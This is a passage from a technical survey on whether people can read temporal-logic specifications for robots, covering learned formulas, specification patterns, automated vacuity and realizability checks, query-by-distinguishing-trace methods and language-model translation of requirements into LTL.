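The formula made the objective readable here, but a neural network still produced the behaviour, and the guarantee covered only the safety requirements. A reader can therefore learn from the hot-dog formula what the robots were trying to do. When a planner is given a formula as a hard requirement, a reader can tell from it what the robot will do, at least within the planner's model. In *Interpretable Policies from Formally-Specified Temporal Properties*, DeCastro, Leung and colleagues instead use formulas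 to help engineers generate difficult traffic situations on demand. They describe a behaviour in STL and search for clusters of parameter values that make a simulated driver produce it.

### Formulas that a program has learned

In much of this literature, a program infers the formula from recorded behaviour, and researchers present readability as the formula's advantage over other models. Camacho and McIlraith compare *p* U *q* with its automaton, whose three states and 24 transitions they consider too many for a person to interpret easily. This comparison overstates the formula's advantage, because the count of 24 comes from listing a separate transition in each state for each of the eight true/false combinations of three propositions. If the transitions are labelled with conditions, such as "*q* is true", five are enough.

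Other researchers use shortness as a stand-in for readability. The program of Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, looks for formulas that explain the observed behaviour well and are also simple. Bombara, Aasi, Belta and their colleagues developed methods that learn STL formulas in the form of decision trees. Siu and colleagues quote one such formula from a 2021 paper by Aasi's group:

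(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

φ₁ = G<sub>[470,491]</sub>(*z* < 1.69), φ₂ = G<sub>[473,490]</sub>(*v<sub>y</sub>* ≥ 3.31), φ₃ = F<sub>[473,491]</sub>(*y* < 10.54).

A person can follow this formula by hand. If *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, *v<sub>y</sub>* must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, *y* must fall below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. Every branch is exact, but the formula doesn't show why the boundary is 1.69 or what kind of behaviour satisfies the whole. Aasi's group later tried to learn more concise trees. Siu and colleagues found no other explicit attempt to make learned specifications more interpretable.

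A reader can also understand every symbol of a learned formula and still be wrong about what it describes. Camacho and McIlraith used a planning problem in which an agent assembles and ships five orders. They generated four kinds of behaviour, each with its own fixed shipping sequence. One learned formula distinguished its target from the other kinds perfectly, but it describes order 5 remaining unshipped until a certain number of stacks is free, rather than the shipping sequence. They remark that most of their learned formulas merely distinguish the target from the alternatives. Lequen (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, describes learned formulas as human-readable but possibly only partial descriptions of how an agent behaves.

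### Patterns and structured English

Many requirements are variations on a few themes, so an expert can write the formula for each theme once, check it carefully and give it a name. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published such specification patterns for software in 1999, and Menghi and colleagues did the same for robot missions. A simple pattern, which Camacho and McIlraith illustrate with a ventilation system, is

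G(*a* → *g*), "whenever *a* is true, *g* is true".

With *hot* for *a* and *fan* for *g*, the pattern requires the fan to be on whenever the room is too hot. With *cleaning* for *a* and ¬*corridor* for *g*, it becomes the second clause of the delivery formula, which a reader who knows the pattern can understand at a glance. Patterns can also include corrections for earlier mistakes, such as Menghi and colleagues' extra clause ¬office U kitchen, which is easy to forget when writing a formula from scratch.

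A reader still has to distinguish similar patterns. G(*a* → F *g*) requires only that whenever *a* holds, *g* holds then or later. If the room is hot from the start and the fan comes on one step later and stays on, G(*hot* → *fan*) is false and G(*hot* → F *fan*) is true. The sentence "when the room gets hot, the ventilation comes on" fits either formula. Both formulas are also true if the room never gets hot.

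With structured English, the engineer fills in a template such as "Whenever ___, the robot shall ___", and software writes the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) explains that NASA's requirements tool FRET translates a restricted English called FRETish into temporal logic with time limits. If each template has one fixed translation, reading the sentence amounts to reading the formula, provided the reader takes the words in the template's sense. Someone who has not learned the rules might take "whenever cleaning" to mean throughout the cleaning or only at the moment it starts. Newcomb and Ochoa consider the need for this knowledge a real drawback, because engineers need training both to write the sentences and to interpret the resulting formulas. They also discuss ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline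 so that people can inspect the order of events by eye.

### Building from named parts

Li and colleagues build large tasks from smaller named ones. One is *Grasped*, which their main text defines in English, leaving the formula to a supplement. The gripper must eventually reach the goal pose while open, it must eventually close, and it must not close before it has reached the pose while open. In symbols, that is roughly

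F(*at_goal* ∧ *open*) ∧ F *closed* ∧ (¬*closed* U (*at_goal* ∧ *open*)).

After checking this once, a reader can rely on the name wherever it appears. But the definition requires less than the name implies. A gripper that closes on empty air satisfies the formula, and so does one that reaches the sausage, moves away and closes somewhere else. The software also found an unexpected shortcut in the formula, a single step in which the gripper is both open and closed. Li and colleagues removed it by adding a fact to a shared store of general knowledge, that a gripper cannot be open and closed at once. A human reader assumes this without noticing, and so interprets the formula slightly differently from the software.

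Order can also cause errors. Li and colleagues define "φ₁ then φ₂" as φ₁ ∧ X F φ₂. This works if φ₁ is a plain proposition, but not if it is F *a*. The trace { }, {*b*}, {*a*} satisfies "F *a* then *b*" although *b* comes first, because "eventually *a*" is true at the start, before *a* has happened.

The hierarchical version of LTLf that Luo and Liu introduced deals with this problem. In one of their examples, robots must pick up and place item *a* first and then fetch *b* and *c* in either order. With *s* for an item's source and *t* for its target, the ordinary formula is

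F(*s<sub>a</sub>* ∧ F(*t<sub>a</sub>* ∧ F(*s<sub>b</sub>* ∧ F *t<sub>b</sub>*) ∧ F(*s<sub>c</sub>* ∧ F *t<sub>c</sub>*))).

The hierarchical specification has F(*A* ∧ F *B* ∧ F *C*) at the top and *A* = F(*s<sub>a</sub>* ∧ F *t<sub>a</sub>*) below it, with *B* and *C* defined likewise. The ordinary formula's automaton has 17 states and 102 transitions, while the automata for the four small formulas have 8 states and 18 transitions in total.

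Luo and Liu warn that one cannot read such a specification by substituting the definitions into the top line. The result simplifies to F(*s<sub>a</sub>* ∧ F *t<sub>a</sub>*) ∧ F(*s<sub>b</sub>* ∧ F *t<sub>b</sub>*) ∧ F(*s<sub>c</sub>* ∧ F *t<sub>c</sub>*), which loses the order of the subtasks. Under their rule, *A* counts as true only at the moment when its subtask is complete, which restores only the order of completions. A robot that can carry several items may therefore pick up *b* before it has placed *a*, as long as it places *b* afterwards. Under the ordinary formula, it would have to return to *b*'s source. A user who asked for *a* to be dealt with first might object to the early pick-up, but the top line does not show that it is allowed, even though it closely resembles the request.

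### The study of hierarchical formulas

Luo and Liu also tested their notation on 25 people recruited online, all with a STEM background at undergraduate level or above. They introduced the participants to temporal logic with a block-sorting task. For each of seven tasks, participants then saw an instruction with an ordinary and a hierarchical specification and chose the one that was clearer and easier to understand. In eight further questions, they saw a single specification, ordinary in four questions and hierarchical in four, and picked the matching instruction from four options.

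| | Ordinary LTLf | Hierarchical LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| Share of preferences | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Correct answers | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| Average time per question | 78.3 seconds | 47.1 seconds |

These figures come from the 20 people who remained after Luo and Liu discarded five responses for low accuracy. They didn't give the cutoff, but said those respondents lacked a solid understanding of temporal logic. They judged this by the same questions that supply the accuracy figures, so a study of how well people understand formulas left out those who understood them worst. The percentages correspond to 52 and 69 correct answers out of 80. If the five excluded people had done no better than chance, including them would lower the results to about 57% and 74%. The hierarchical form would still be well ahead, so the exclusion does little to weaken the comparison. It is a bigger problem for the claim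 that people can simply read formulas, because a fifth of a technically educated group did too badly to be counted, even after an introduction.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Luo and Liu acknowledge that the paired versions are not equivalent, so participants were not reading the same requirement in two notations. In one preference question, the ordinary version contains the same clause twice, which probably made it less appealing. Choosing among four instructions tests whether someone has the gist of a formula, but they could choose correctly without noticing that the formula lets the robot pick up the second item early. The preference for the hierarchical version also disappeared for a task with simpler ordering constraints, which suggests that the benefit depends on how complicated the task is.

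### How much evidence lies behind the claim

Researchers rarely tested whether people could interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". They found 38, of which 25 made a relevant claim about people reading or using formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research to support their method, but none built the cited findings into its algorithm. None had anyone other than its authors interpret the specifications it produced.

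The audit searched only one database for three words, so it would have missed a paper that wrote only of "readable" formulas. A lack of tests also doesn't show that a claim is false. But the audit does show that the confidence expressed in these papers had little basis. Some of it seems to come from how easily formulas can be translated. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, recommends STL for interpretable models partly because its expressions convert easily into natural language. Siu and colleagues observe that researchers usually do this conversion by hand for the paper. The person translating already knows what the formula should mean, so a fluent English version is poor evidence that a newcomer could have produced it.

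Later researchers did show people formulas, including Luo and Liu in their study and Hurley and colleagues in their work on STL the same year.

A defender can reply that the claim is about trained engineers. Most people cannot read a circuit diagram, but engineers can still use one to inspect a circuit. Siu and colleagues accept that people who are expert in both the notation and the system can probably interpret the formulas to some degree. They add that experts seldom practise checking specifications by hand, and that training modelled on auditing or quality assurance might help. In their experiment, participants familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though their scores still varied a good deal.

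This reply narrows the claim more than some of its proponents would like. Camacho and McIlraith support their premise "in small measure" by the wide use of LTL among non-experts who specify what they want from software. That shows people write formulas, not that they read them correctly. Li and colleagues present their language as an interface for the user, and the Pennsylvania project also has the user express intent in logic. If reading requires an expert, someone has to find and pay one, and Newcomb and Ochoa say such expertise is so scarce and expensive that organisations skip formal analysis or reserve it for a few requirements. Siu and colleagues doubt that any meaningful number of robot users have this experience.

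An engineer who reads the formula for the user would probably notice the missing sample, but cannot tell from the formula whether the user minds a robot finishing its crossing after a cleaner has started work. Only the user can answer that, and a user who doesn't read temporal logic will need to see the question in another form.

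## The case for machine analysis and example behaviours

A user who cannot read a formula can often still say whether a particular run of the robot would be acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026) rely on this ability in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, and other researchers share their view that people should not have to inspect formulas unaided. Software can search a formula for features that usually indicate a mistake, then generate example runs for the user to accept or reject where doubts remain.

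### Formulas that every robot obeys, or none

The most basic mistakes make a formula useless. An unsatisfiable formula is false on every trace, so no robot can obey it, while a tautology is true on every trace, so any robot obeys it, even one that never moves. One procedure can test for both, because a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

Even people with training write tautologies. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran an online survey in which people with a working knowledge of temporal logic turned sentences into formulas with time limits. One sentence required a vehicle's speed *v* to go over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic answered

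F<sub>[0,30]</sub>((*v* > 100) → G<sub>[0,20]</sub>(*v* > 100)).

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its left-hand side is false, and "eventually" requires only one such moment. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the implication is true at time 0. A parked car therefore satisfies the formula. Replacing → with ∧ would have expressed the sentence correctly.

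Dokhanchi and colleagues ran the survey because a few users of their drawing tool, which converts diagrams into formulas, produced incorrect specifications. They wanted to know whether the tool caused the errors. The preliminary results suggested that it did not, since people who wrote the formulas directly also made errors.

The same test applies to a set of requirements. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) runs it on formulas produced by small language models. If the requirements are consistent, the checker returns a trace that satisfies them all. If they conflict, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the requirements that is contradictory on its own. Suppose a hospital manager wants the delivery robot to carry the cleaner's supplies and adds G(cleaning → corridor). Together with G(cleaning → ¬corridor), this is still satisfiable, but nobody ever cleans in the example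 trace. If the manager also adds F cleaning, the three clauses contradict each other, and the core contains those three but not the delivery requirement.

An example trace can also show which facts the software lacks. For the original delivery formula, the checker might return a trace that repeats the state {lab, ward} for ever. This trace satisfies both halves of the formula by putting the robot in two rooms at once, which is possible because the checker's input doesn't specify that the rooms don't overlap.

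### Parts that make no difference

A formula can pass this test and still contain a part that has no effect. Dokhanchi and colleagues check for two such faults. A clause is redundant if it follows from the other clauses. A formula is vacuous if replacing some proposition in it, or some negated proposition, with "false" does not change which traces the formula allows.

A redundant clause may be harmless repetition, but it can also come from a misunderstanding. Suppose a user asks the robot to take medicine to the ward and to bring a sample there from the lab. An engineer writes F ward ∧ F(lab ∧ F ward). The second clause implies F ward, so the software reports the first as redundant. One arrival would satisfy both clauses, which gives the engineer a reason to ask whether the user expected two trips.

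The vacuity check can catch a hospital version of the parked car example. Suppose the engineer writes F(lab → F ward) where F(lab ∧ F ward) was needed. The formula is not a tautology, because a robot that never leaves the lab violates it. The vacuity check replaces *ward* with "false", which leaves F ¬lab. Since a robot in the ward is outside the lab, the two formulas allow the same traces. The software can then report that the formula meant to specify a delivery requires only that the robot be outside the lab at some moment.

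The software needs to know that the rooms are separate, however. If it treats *lab* and *ward* as unrelated symbols, it must consider a trace in which both are always true. That trace satisfies the original formula and violates F ¬lab, so the check finds nothing wrong. Dokhanchi and colleagues solve the corresponding problem for numerical thresholds. Any speed over 100 is also over 80, so their program first splits the scale into "over 100" and "over 80 but not over 100". With that preparation, it can detect that *speed* > 100 has no effect in

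F<sub>[0,10]</sub>(*speed* > 100 ∨ F<sub>[0,10]</sub>(*speed* > 80)).

The splitting can be slow because *n* overlapping thresholds may produce up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. The debugging program also handles only formulas whose temporal operators are "always" and "eventually" with time limits, so it cannot handle a clause such as ¬ward U lab.

### Runs that test nothing

A formula can be true for a trivial reason on some runs but not others. G(cleaning → ¬corridor) is a meaningful rule, but if nobody cleans during a test run, the run satisfies it wherever the robot goes. The same replacement method detects this. The rule is equivalent to G(¬cleaning ∨ ¬corridor). Replacing ¬corridor with "false" leaves G ¬cleaning, and replacing ¬cleaning with "false" leaves G ¬corridor. A run that satisfies either of these shorter formulas has not really tested the rule.

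The check therefore flags runs without cleaning and runs in which the robot never enters the corridor. A run counts as a test only if someone cleans the corridor and the robot uses it at another time. A month of successful night deliveries might contain no such run.

Time limits complicate the calculation. Suppose the timed version of the rule covers one hour:

G<sub>[0,3600]</sub>(↑cleaning → F<sub>[0,30]</sub> G<sub>[0,600]</sub> ¬corridor).

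A two-hour log does not test the rule if cleaning begins only after 70 minutes. Dokhanchi and colleagues' program works out when each condition on the left of an arrow can affect the result, then checks whether the condition ever held during that period. For nested operators it adds up the intervals, which an engineer could easily get wrong by hand.

### Tasks that the robot cannot guarantee

A satisfiable formula can still be unrealizable. This is true of the delivery formula when the corridor is the only route to the ward and no assumptions are stated about the cleaner. Some runs satisfy the formula, such as those without cleaning, but if cleaning starts at once and never ends, the robot cannot reach the ward without breaking the cleaning rule.

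Some existing tools include realizability tests. Newcomb and Ochoa describe how NASA's FRET translates some of its requirements into models that other programs analyse for realizability. But users can't tell from the word "unrealizable" alone what to change, and Raman and Kress-Gazit have studied how to explain such failures to people who give tasks to robots. One possible explanation is a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to defeat the robot whatever the robot does. In the games that reactive synthesis uses, one side always has a winning strategy, so if the robot has none, the software can compute the environment's. In the delivery example, the counterstrategy is to start cleaning and never stop. Software can also look for a small set of clauses that is unrealizable by itself. In this example, F ward and the cleaning rule are enough to make the specification unrealizable, so the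 user need not reconsider the visit to the lab.

The user will probably reply that cleaning does end. The engineer adds the assumption G F ¬cleaning and repeats the test. On the map with a three-cell corridor, the task is still unrealizable, but the new counterstrategy is to start cleaning while the robot is in the middle cell, a case the user's request overlooked. The user can now say that the robot should carry on, and the engineer can relax the rule.

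The engineer could instead leave the rule too strict and assume that cleaning never starts while the robot is in the corridor. The analysis identifies the right case but doesn't settle whether the rule or the assumption should change. Dokhanchi and colleagues mention methods that automatically relax a specification the robot cannot satisfy on its map. These have the same limitation, because a specification the robot can satisfy may still not be what the user wants.

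A specification can also become realizable because the robot can break the assumptions itself, a defect that Maoz and Ringert have studied. Software can check for this by replacing the robot's requirements with "false" and testing whether φₑ → false is realizable. This formula is true only if the assumptions φₑ are false, so any winning strategy breaks them. If the hospital's assumptions include G F cleaning, the winning strategy is the one described earlier, in which the robot parks in the corridor for ever. If the engineer deletes G F cleaning, that strategy no longer works, because a cleaner who never comes satisfies the other two assumptions whatever the robot does.

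### The delivery formula under every check

| Check | What the software tests | Result for the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Is the formula true on every trace, or on none? | Neither |
| Redundancy | Does either half follow from the other? | No |
| Vacuity | Can "false" replace a part without any effect? | No |
| Vacuity on a run | Did this run test the cleaning rule? | Not if nobody cleaned or the robot avoided the corridor |
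| Realizability | Can the robot guarantee the task? | Not if cleaning may be endless or may start while it is crossing |
| Breakable assumptions | Can the robot make the assumptions false? | Yes, if they include G F cleaning |

The checks expose the overly strict clause only if the map has no route other than the corridor. If there is a detour through the basement, the task is realizable, so no counterstrategy exists, and the robot takes the detour.

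None of the checks detects the missing sample. F(lab ∧ F ward) would be correct for a robot that has to inspect the lab and then the ward, and nothing in the formula indicates that this user wanted something else. Dokhanchi and colleagues say that their program identifies only some of the logical problems in a specification. The software has to query the user to find out which sensible formula they mean.

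### Questions by distinguishing trace

Asking the user to read two formulas and choose one would bring back the original difficulty. Software can instead look for a distinguishing trace, one that a candidate formula allows and another forbids, and ask only about that. The procedure is:

1. Collect a set of candidate formulas that fit everything the user has said so far.
2. Choose two of them and search for a trace on which they differ.
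3. If no such trace exists, the two are equivalent. Discard one of them without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, show the trace to the user and ask whether the robot may behave like that.
5. Discard every candidate that disagrees with the answer, and return to step 2 until one candidate is left.

For finite traces, step 2 can use automata. The software translates both formulas into automata and combines them into one that accepts a trace if exactly one of the two formulas allows it. A shortest path to an accepting state gives a shortest distinguishing trace.

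Suppose an engineer is unsure about three features of the delivery. May the robot visit the ward before it has been to the lab? May a robot that is in the corridor when cleaning starts finish its crossing? May it leave the ward afterwards? Each possible set of answers corresponds to a formula, which makes eight candidates. The last state in each of these traces repeats for ever:

| Trace to show | If the user accepts it | If the user rejects it |
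|---|---|---|
| {ward}, {corridor}, {lab}, {corridor}, {ward} | no extra clause | add ¬ward U lab |
| { }, {lab}, {corridor}, {corridor, cleaning}, {ward, cleaning} | use the relaxed cleaning rule | keep G(cleaning → ¬corridor) |
| { }, {lab}, {corridor}, {ward}, {corridor}, {lab} | no extra clause | add F G ward |

Each question halves the remaining candidates, from eight to four, two and one, so three answers are enough. At that rate, twenty questions can distinguish about a million candidates. A user who sees an animation of these runs does not need to know that the clause ¬ward U lab exists.

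This procedure's value may come from having the software choose the example. In a study by Hurley and colleagues, people who constructed their own example trajectories were not significantly more accurate than a control group.

### One demonstration and a few answers

In *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) generate candidate specifications from a sentence and a single demonstration. In their system, LtlTalk, a user types a command for a robot on a grid of wet and dry tiles, then steers the robot through one run that carries out the command.

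A single acceptable run fits far too many formulas, including the formula "true". Unacceptable runs would narrow the choice, but people find it confusing to demonstrate how not to do a task. Gavran and colleagues therefore infer unacceptable runs from the user's demonstration. They assume that the user stops as soon as the task is complete, so stopping any earlier counts as a failure. They also assume that the user does no unnecessary work, so if the user picks up two items, picking up only one counts as a failure. A solver then searches for short formulas that accept the demonstration and reject the inferred failures, favouring those whose terms overlap with the words of the command.

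For the command "take one red item from (7,4)", the system produced four candidate formulas: pick one red item, pick one item of any colour, pick every red item, or pick every red item but only after crossing a wet tile. It first showed the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejected this, which eliminated "any colour". It then showed the robot reaching the square without crossing a wet tile and taking one of two red items. The user accepted this, which eliminated both "every red item" formulas and left only the first candidate.

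The software also searches for the shortest trace and simplest world that distinguish the candidates, so the user can answer quickly. Most of the ten test tasks needed one demonstration, fewer than four questions and less than 20 seconds. Gavran and colleagues then generalise each result into a rule, so a robot that has learned to take a red item from one place can also interpret a command to take triangles from another.

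The assumptions about the demonstrator can, however, lead the software to reject the formula the user intended. Suppose a nurse demonstrates the delivery and then, out of habit, drives the robot back to its dock. The software will treat the shorter run that ends at the ward as a failure. Because F(lab ∧ F ward) accepts that run, the software excludes the formula before it asks any questions. Every remaining candidate requires something more than arrival at the ward, so the nurse can no longer choose the intended formula.

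The system also covers only tasks that a finite run can complete once and for all, such as errands. This excludes standing rules such as G(cleaning → ¬corridor), which the robot could still break after any finite run.

Later systems combine similar elements. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) extends the approach to STL. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues learned an automaton instead of a formula and found that a plain-language description greatly reduced the amount of demonstration data needed. LLMon, a 2025 system described by Andresel and colleagues, uses language models to produce several readings of a requirement, then helps the user choose among them by showing traces that distinguish them.

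### Searching millions of candidates

A short list of candidates may leave out the right one. To avoid this, Roy and Huang generate every LTLf formula up to a certain size and keep all those that agree with the user's answers. They prove that the procedure ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one if the intended formula is in that collection, the user's answers are correct, and the software compares all competing formulas. Unlike some earlier methods, theirs never requires the user to say whether a formula is correct or to invent a counterexample.

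In one example, the user wants every pickup to lead to a delivery with no other pickup in between. The software's current guess only requires a delivery at some time after each pickup. The software shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, and the user rejects it, which rules out the guess. The whole process takes 16 questions, or 20 if the user gives no hint in words.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, 16 of them in simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service. A program given the target took the user's place. When the software compared all rivals, it identified the target in all 180 trials, from as many as 5.1 million generated formulas. After ten randomly chosen example runs, it needed an average of only 6.2 further questions for unrestricted traces and 2.5 in the simulated environments.

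They also tried a shortcut that compares the current guess with only three rivals before stopping. In the environments, this left 135 of 320 runs with a wrong formula. Sixty random test runs exposed only 3 of these 135 errors, and 300 exposed 21. The remaining wrong formulas disagreed with the target on an estimated 0.2% of random runs at most. For a robot that makes a hundred deliveries a day, that would be up to one disagreement every five days. But a planner doesn't choose its runs at random, and if the disagreement involves a shorter route, the planner may take that route every time. These results are a good argument for deliberately searching for distinguishing traces, since a user could watch hundreds of ordinary simulations without seeing one that reveals the error.

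Restricting the questions to possible runs saves the user from judging impossible ones, but it also makes some formulas indistinguishable. In the taxi environment, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick the passenger up and eventually deliver them" allow the same possible runs, because the taxi must pick up a passenger before delivering them. On the hospital map, a robot that starts at the dock must pass through the lab to reach the ward, so F ward and F(lab ∧ F ward) allow the same possible runs. The software starts from the smallest formula that fits, so it could well return F ward. If the hospital later opens a door between the dock and the ward, a robot given F ward will stop visiting the lab.

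Formula size is the main practical limit. Size is the number of operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counted as one. The largest targets had a size of seven and took about eight seconds each. With the limit raised to nine, one run of the software generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The delivery formula has a size of ten. Its two halves have sizes of five and four, so an engineer could have the software learn them separately, but the user would then have to judge each robot run by one rule at a time and ignore violations of the other.

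### Edge cases without a user

Distinguishing traces can also be used to correct formulas automatically. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a sentence into four candidate LTLf formulas. For each candidate, the software computes the traces that only that candidate allows, and the traces that it forbids but another candidate allows. From each group, the software selects a few short traces that together exercise as many of the automaton's transitions as possible. This generates edge cases systematically, because every selected trace is allowed under one reading of the sentence and forbidden under another.

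A language model then judges, in the user's place, whether each trace fits the sentence. The software returns these judgements to the translating models, which revise their formulas. Across six versions of four test sets, the results ranged from 0.7 percentage points below ordinary prompting with examples to 5.4 points above it, a modest gain for such a complex method.

One comparison in the paper suggests that a human answer would have added more. Some of the test sentences are ambiguous because they use words such as "first". "First go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not permit an earlier visit to B, as in the kitchen and office example. On one set, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 100% after Saha and colleagues removed such sentences. The reference formulas favoured the looser reading, but a model given only the sentence has no way to determine which reading the writer intended. A user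 could resolve the ambiguity by looking at one run in which the robot enters B early.

Saha and colleagues also applied the method to 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. It produced a final formula for 107 of them. One was a tautology, which a validity check would have caught. For each of the other 106, the software produced a shortest trace that violated the formula, and members of the research team judged whether the trace also violated the law. They agreed that it did in 89 cases. The remaining 17 formulas may well be too strict, since each forbids a trace that the raters could not confidently call illegal. The 89 passed only one test each, which could not show whether they were too permissive because nobody examined a trace that the formula allows.

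The method cannot detect a mistake that all four translations share, because no trace distinguishes them and the process stops. For example, every translation of the delivery request might omit the sample, and then no edge case would concern it. Saha and colleagues accept this limitation because they found that the models agreed on a correct translation much more often than on a wrong one. But agreement is common for simple instructions, and on a set of real robot tasks the four translations were equivalent for 86.7% of the sentences, so the method could generate no questions about them.

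### Missing candidates and wrong answers

Questions about traces lead to the intended formula only if it is among the candidates. Andresel and colleagues give three readings of "every request is followed by a grant", with the grant in the same step, in the next step, or at any later step. Suppose a user would accept a grant in the same step or any later one, which matches none of the three. The software shows a trace with a request, an empty step and then a grant. The user accepts it, which rules out the first two readings, so the software returns the third. That formula wrongly forbids a grant in the same step. The user answered correctly, and nothing in the exchange indicated a problem.

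A larger set of candidates reduces this risk but takes more computation. Software can use the user's own description to narrow the search, and Roy and Huang tested this with hints such as "something required is missing". When the hints restricted the search, correct ones reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Incorrect ones lowered the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%, because the software could settle on a wrong formula in the restricted set before looking further. When the hints affected only the order of comparison, incorrect ones did no harm as long as the software compared all the rival formulas. Systems such as LtlTalk, which build their short list from the user's sentence, use the riskier method of restricting the search.

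The user must also answer correctly. If 10% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that all three answers about the eight delivery candidates are right is 0.9³, or 73%. For 16 answers, about the average number in Roy and Huang's unrestricted tests, it is 19%. One wrong answer permanently eliminates the intended formula. If there are few candidates, a later answer may eliminate all the others, which reveals that there was an error. But when there are millions, some formula will usually fit the mistaken answers, and the software will return it with no sign of the error. Roy and Huang's simulated user never made a mistake, and they leave human users and unreliable answers to future work.

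Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the 73% to 92%, but would require nine questions. This again assumes independent errors, and a user who misses the cleaner in the animation once will probably miss it all three times.

A justified rejection can also lead the software to infer the wrong requirements. Suppose the three delivery runs appear as animations in which the robot's tray is empty, and the user rejects all three because the sample is missing. The software works only with the four propositions, so it infers that the robot must not enter the ward before the lab, must never be in the corridor during cleaning and must remain in the ward at the end. It returns the strictest of the eight formulas, and the robot may still arrive without the sample.

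## The case for translation by language models

In the last example, the software had no proposition for the sample, so no answer from the user could add it to the formula. A language model can take its propositions from the user's sentence. Researchers who favour this approach would let users state tasks in ordinary language, have a language model write the formula, and have a calibrated procedure reject any doubtful formula. The user then doesn't have to read temporal logic or judge a series of animations. How useful this is depends on how often the model writes the right formula and how well the procedure recognises a wrong one.

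### From a sentence to a formula

Most systems divide the work into steps, for which English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, give definitions. Lifting finds the phrases that describe basic facts or actions and replaces them with placeholders. Translation turns the lifted sentence into a formula. Grounding links each placeholder to a condition that the robot's software knows by name. For the delivery, lifting might produce "*p*₁, *p*₂, and stay out of *p*₃ while *p*₄", and translation

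F(*p*₁ ∧ F *p*₂) ∧ G(*p*₄ → ¬*p*₃).

If grounding then links *p*₁ to picking up the sample in the lab and *p*₂ to putting it down in the ward, a robot with an empty tray no longer satisfies the formula.

NL2TL, which Chen, Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023, translates sentences into temporal logic in two main steps. As English and colleagues describe it, GPT-3.5 first turns "You have an apple until you eat it" into "prop1 until prop2", and T5, a much smaller model trained for the purpose, then writes the formula. The lifted sentence looks the same whether the original concerns apples or hospital corridors, so T5 only has to learn the temporal structure. Lang2LTL, by Liu and colleagues, from the same period, also used large language models to translate commands into temporal logic.

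Later systems add more checks around the model. LTLGUARD, the toolchain of Andresel and colleagues, looks up sentences similar in structure to the input and adds them to the prompt together with their formulas. While the model writes, a grammar blocks any continuation that would break LTL syntax. A parser then checks the result, and only valid formulas go on to the consistency check.

The consistency check can also expose a mistranslation. In one trial, the model translated "no request shall be granted" as G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The trial's requirements contradicted one another even without this error, but the checker traced the conflict to G ¬request and a requirement that some request be made, although the original sentences for those two requirements are compatible.

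*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents REQ2LTL, a system in which a language model breaks a requirement into a tree of scopes ("always", "in this mode"), relations ("if", "until") and basic statements. Fixed rules, rather than the model, then convert the tree into an LTL formula. An engineer can inspect a drawing of the tree before this conversion.

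### How accurate the translations are

Published accuracy depends heavily on which steps a test includes. English and colleagues built a benchmark with three settings and measured the steps separately. The table gives percentages for the best component at each step, and for the whole pipeline with NL2TL as the translator:

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
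| Lifting (overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Translation, given correct lifting | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grounding (every proposition in the sentence correct) | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| Whole pipeline | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |

Translation seems to be a solved problem except when the formula has to refer to specific things. In the warehouse, the model had to match "long chair" to *bench* and "glass for alcoholic beverage" to *wine_glass*. The tests used no model newer than GPT-4.1-mini for grounding, and current models would probably do better.

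The bottom row may even overstate the pipeline's accuracy. It counts 46.2% of warehouse formulas as correct, although grounding was fully correct in at most 13% of cases. Eight of the paper's nine end-to-end figures are identical to its results on a looser test. That test only requires a formula to accept one sample trace and reject another, so a formula with a wrong proposition can pass.

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o 112 complex requirements from two aerospace systems. It found 98.5% of the basic propositions but produced only 49 correct formulas, because it failed to preserve how the parts fit together. REQ2LTL, which uses fixed rules to assemble the parts, reached 88.4% accuracy on aerospace requirements.

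Newer models do better without such help. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six of them 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The models did worst, averaging 17%, on a short requirement that allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Their formulas tended to permit the override when neither condition holds, without forbidding it when one does. The same mistake would turn "the robot may use the lift except at visiting time" into G(¬visiting → lift_allowed), which a robot would not violate by using the lift at visiting time.

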